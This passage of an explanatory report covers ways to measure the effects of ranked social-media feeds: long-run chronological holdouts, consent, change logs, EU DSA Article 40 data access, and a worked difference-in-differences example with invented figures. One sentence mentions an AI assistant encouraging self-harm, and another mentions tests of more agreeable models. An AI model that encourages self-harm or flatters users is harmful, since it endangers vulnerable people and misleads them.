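New accounts are the best candidates for that group because the platform's ranking hasn't yet affected whom they follow. After several years, they would be close to a baseline of users never exposed to ranking on that service, though many of them would have used ranked feeds elsewhere.

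People also drop out of long holdouts, and those who remain after three years may be unusually loyal. When researchers measure time spent, they can count people who quit as spending zero minutes. To measure opinions or wellbeing, they would have to find and survey the people who quit.

A holdout of any length still misses equilibrium effects.

### Consent, cost and fairness

The Indian platform in Kalra's experiment relied on its terms of service instead of asking each user for consent. Asking would respect users' choices more, but it would bring back the recruitment problem that affected the Meta study.

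A platform could instead tell everyone that new accounts start on different feeds, explain why and show them how to switch. That seems acceptable for a feed people can leave with one tap. Researchers should still ask permission before surveying people about their politics or linking their answers to their activity.

Whether it is fair to hold people out depends on what they miss. The evidence doesn't show that ranked feeds are generally better for users than chronological ones, or the reverse, so starting someone on either doesn't deprive them of a known benefit. Withholding a scam filter, or an update that stops an AI assistant from encouraging self-harm, would deprive them of one, so platforms should give such protections to the holdout group too. The comparison would still show the effect of ranking, because both groups would have the same protections.

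Researchers should also decide in advance which results would end an experiment early. If the chronological group were much better off, ending the experiment would mean changing the feed for everyone else.

The cost to the platform would be modest. If 1 percent of users spent 35 minutes a day on the service instead of 50, total use would fall by 0.3 percent, and advertising revenue would probably fall by a similar amount. A large platform could often use a much smaller group.

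### Public records of changes

Researchers can interpret a holdout only if they know what the other users were getting. Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election showed how easily a comparison condition can shift without readers knowing. Bagchi and colleagues call for platforms to consistently disclose major algorithm changes.

Even a change to one weight can matter. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes how Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. Critics said this spread more misinformation and violent content, and Facebook eventually reversed it. A researcher whose study spanned either change would have needed to know the date of that change to report results from before and after it separately.

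A useful log would also include which part of the service changed. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that recommend content, including the home page, search and autoplay. The log shouldn't include every test, because platforms run thousands a year. It could cover changes that reach most users and any change that reaches a holdout group, and auditors could get the full record. Publishing exact weights immediately could help spammers, so a platform might publish the date of a change at once and the details some months later.

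Logs could help with a weakness in the DSA's yearly audits, which is that a recommender system can change the week after an audit ends. Solarova and colleagues explain that the auditors' methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow.

But a company writes its own log, and the log may be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on the reasons TikTok gives for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34 percent of videos with "You commented on similar videos". Outsiders would need to test the service to see whether its behavior matched the log.

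### Research access under Article 40

Platforms already have results from many randomized tests, and Article 40 of the DSA may let researchers see them. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. The research must concern either systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or minors, or measures meant to reduce those risks.

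The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, gives examples of data that researchers can request, including the results of A/B tests (experiments that randomly give users different versions), change logs for content moderation systems, and records of what individual users saw. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work with the data inside a secure system. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, most often Ireland, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request, but can take longer if it gives reasons.

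Some of the platforms' tests could be unintentional encouragement designs. If a company once moved the non-profiled switch from a menu to the home page for a random tenth of its users, the test would have created a difference in uptake between those users and the rest. Researchers could estimate the effect of using the non-profiled option by dividing the difference in any recorded outcome by the difference in uptake, as long as the new layout hadn't affected people in other ways.

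However, Article 40 covers only data that companies hold, and nothing in the procedure obliges a company to run a new experiment. If a platform has never kept a chronological holdout, it can tell researchers that the data do not exist. A rule requiring holdouts would therefore make Article 40 considerably more useful.

Researchers also need to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described these as highly superficial so far, in a keynote reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers may request data that a catalogue doesn't mention, but they would have to guess that a particular test took place.

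Progress has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said in September that they had not yet approved any. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a research team's application for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025. It was rejected on 19 February 2026, after almost the full 80 working days, for failing five of seven criteria.

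Article 40 could eventually help researchers study AI assistants too, since the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. Researchers might request OpenAI's tests of memory or of more agreeable models, if they could link those tests to a systemic risk. OpenAI might object that the designation covers only search.

### Comparing the Netherlands with other countries

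Meta's Dutch redesign could help show how a chronological feed affects the people who switch to it. Researchers could compare the change in daily use in the Netherlands with the change elsewhere in the EU, a method called difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented.

| | Netherlands | Other EU countries | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the chronological feed | 2% → 13% | 2% → 3% | 10 points |
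| Daily use in minutes | 50 → 47.9 | 50 → 49.4 | −1.5 |

Dividing −1.5 by 0.10 again gives 15 minutes less for each person who switched because of the redesign. This assumes that, without the redesign, daily use would have changed by the same amount in the Netherlands as elsewhere. With random reminders, chance makes the two halves alike, but here news about the lawsuit might have persuaded some Dutch people to spend less time on Facebook whichever feed they had.

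Having millions of Dutch users doesn't solve this problem, because anything that affected the whole country would affect all of them. Researchers could check whether the Dutch and other figures had moved together for several years before the redesign. They could also repeat the calculation for each of the other 26 EU countries, as if that country had been the one with the redesign. If the redesign had no effect and all 27 countries were equally likely to show the largest fall, the Netherlands would show it about 4 percent of the time.

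Comparing with Belgium seems natural but could miss some of the effect, because many Belgians read posts in Dutch. If Dutch creators changed what they posted, Belgian feeds would change too.

A vetted researcher could request the figures for this comparison under Article 40, and Meta wouldn't have to run anything new.
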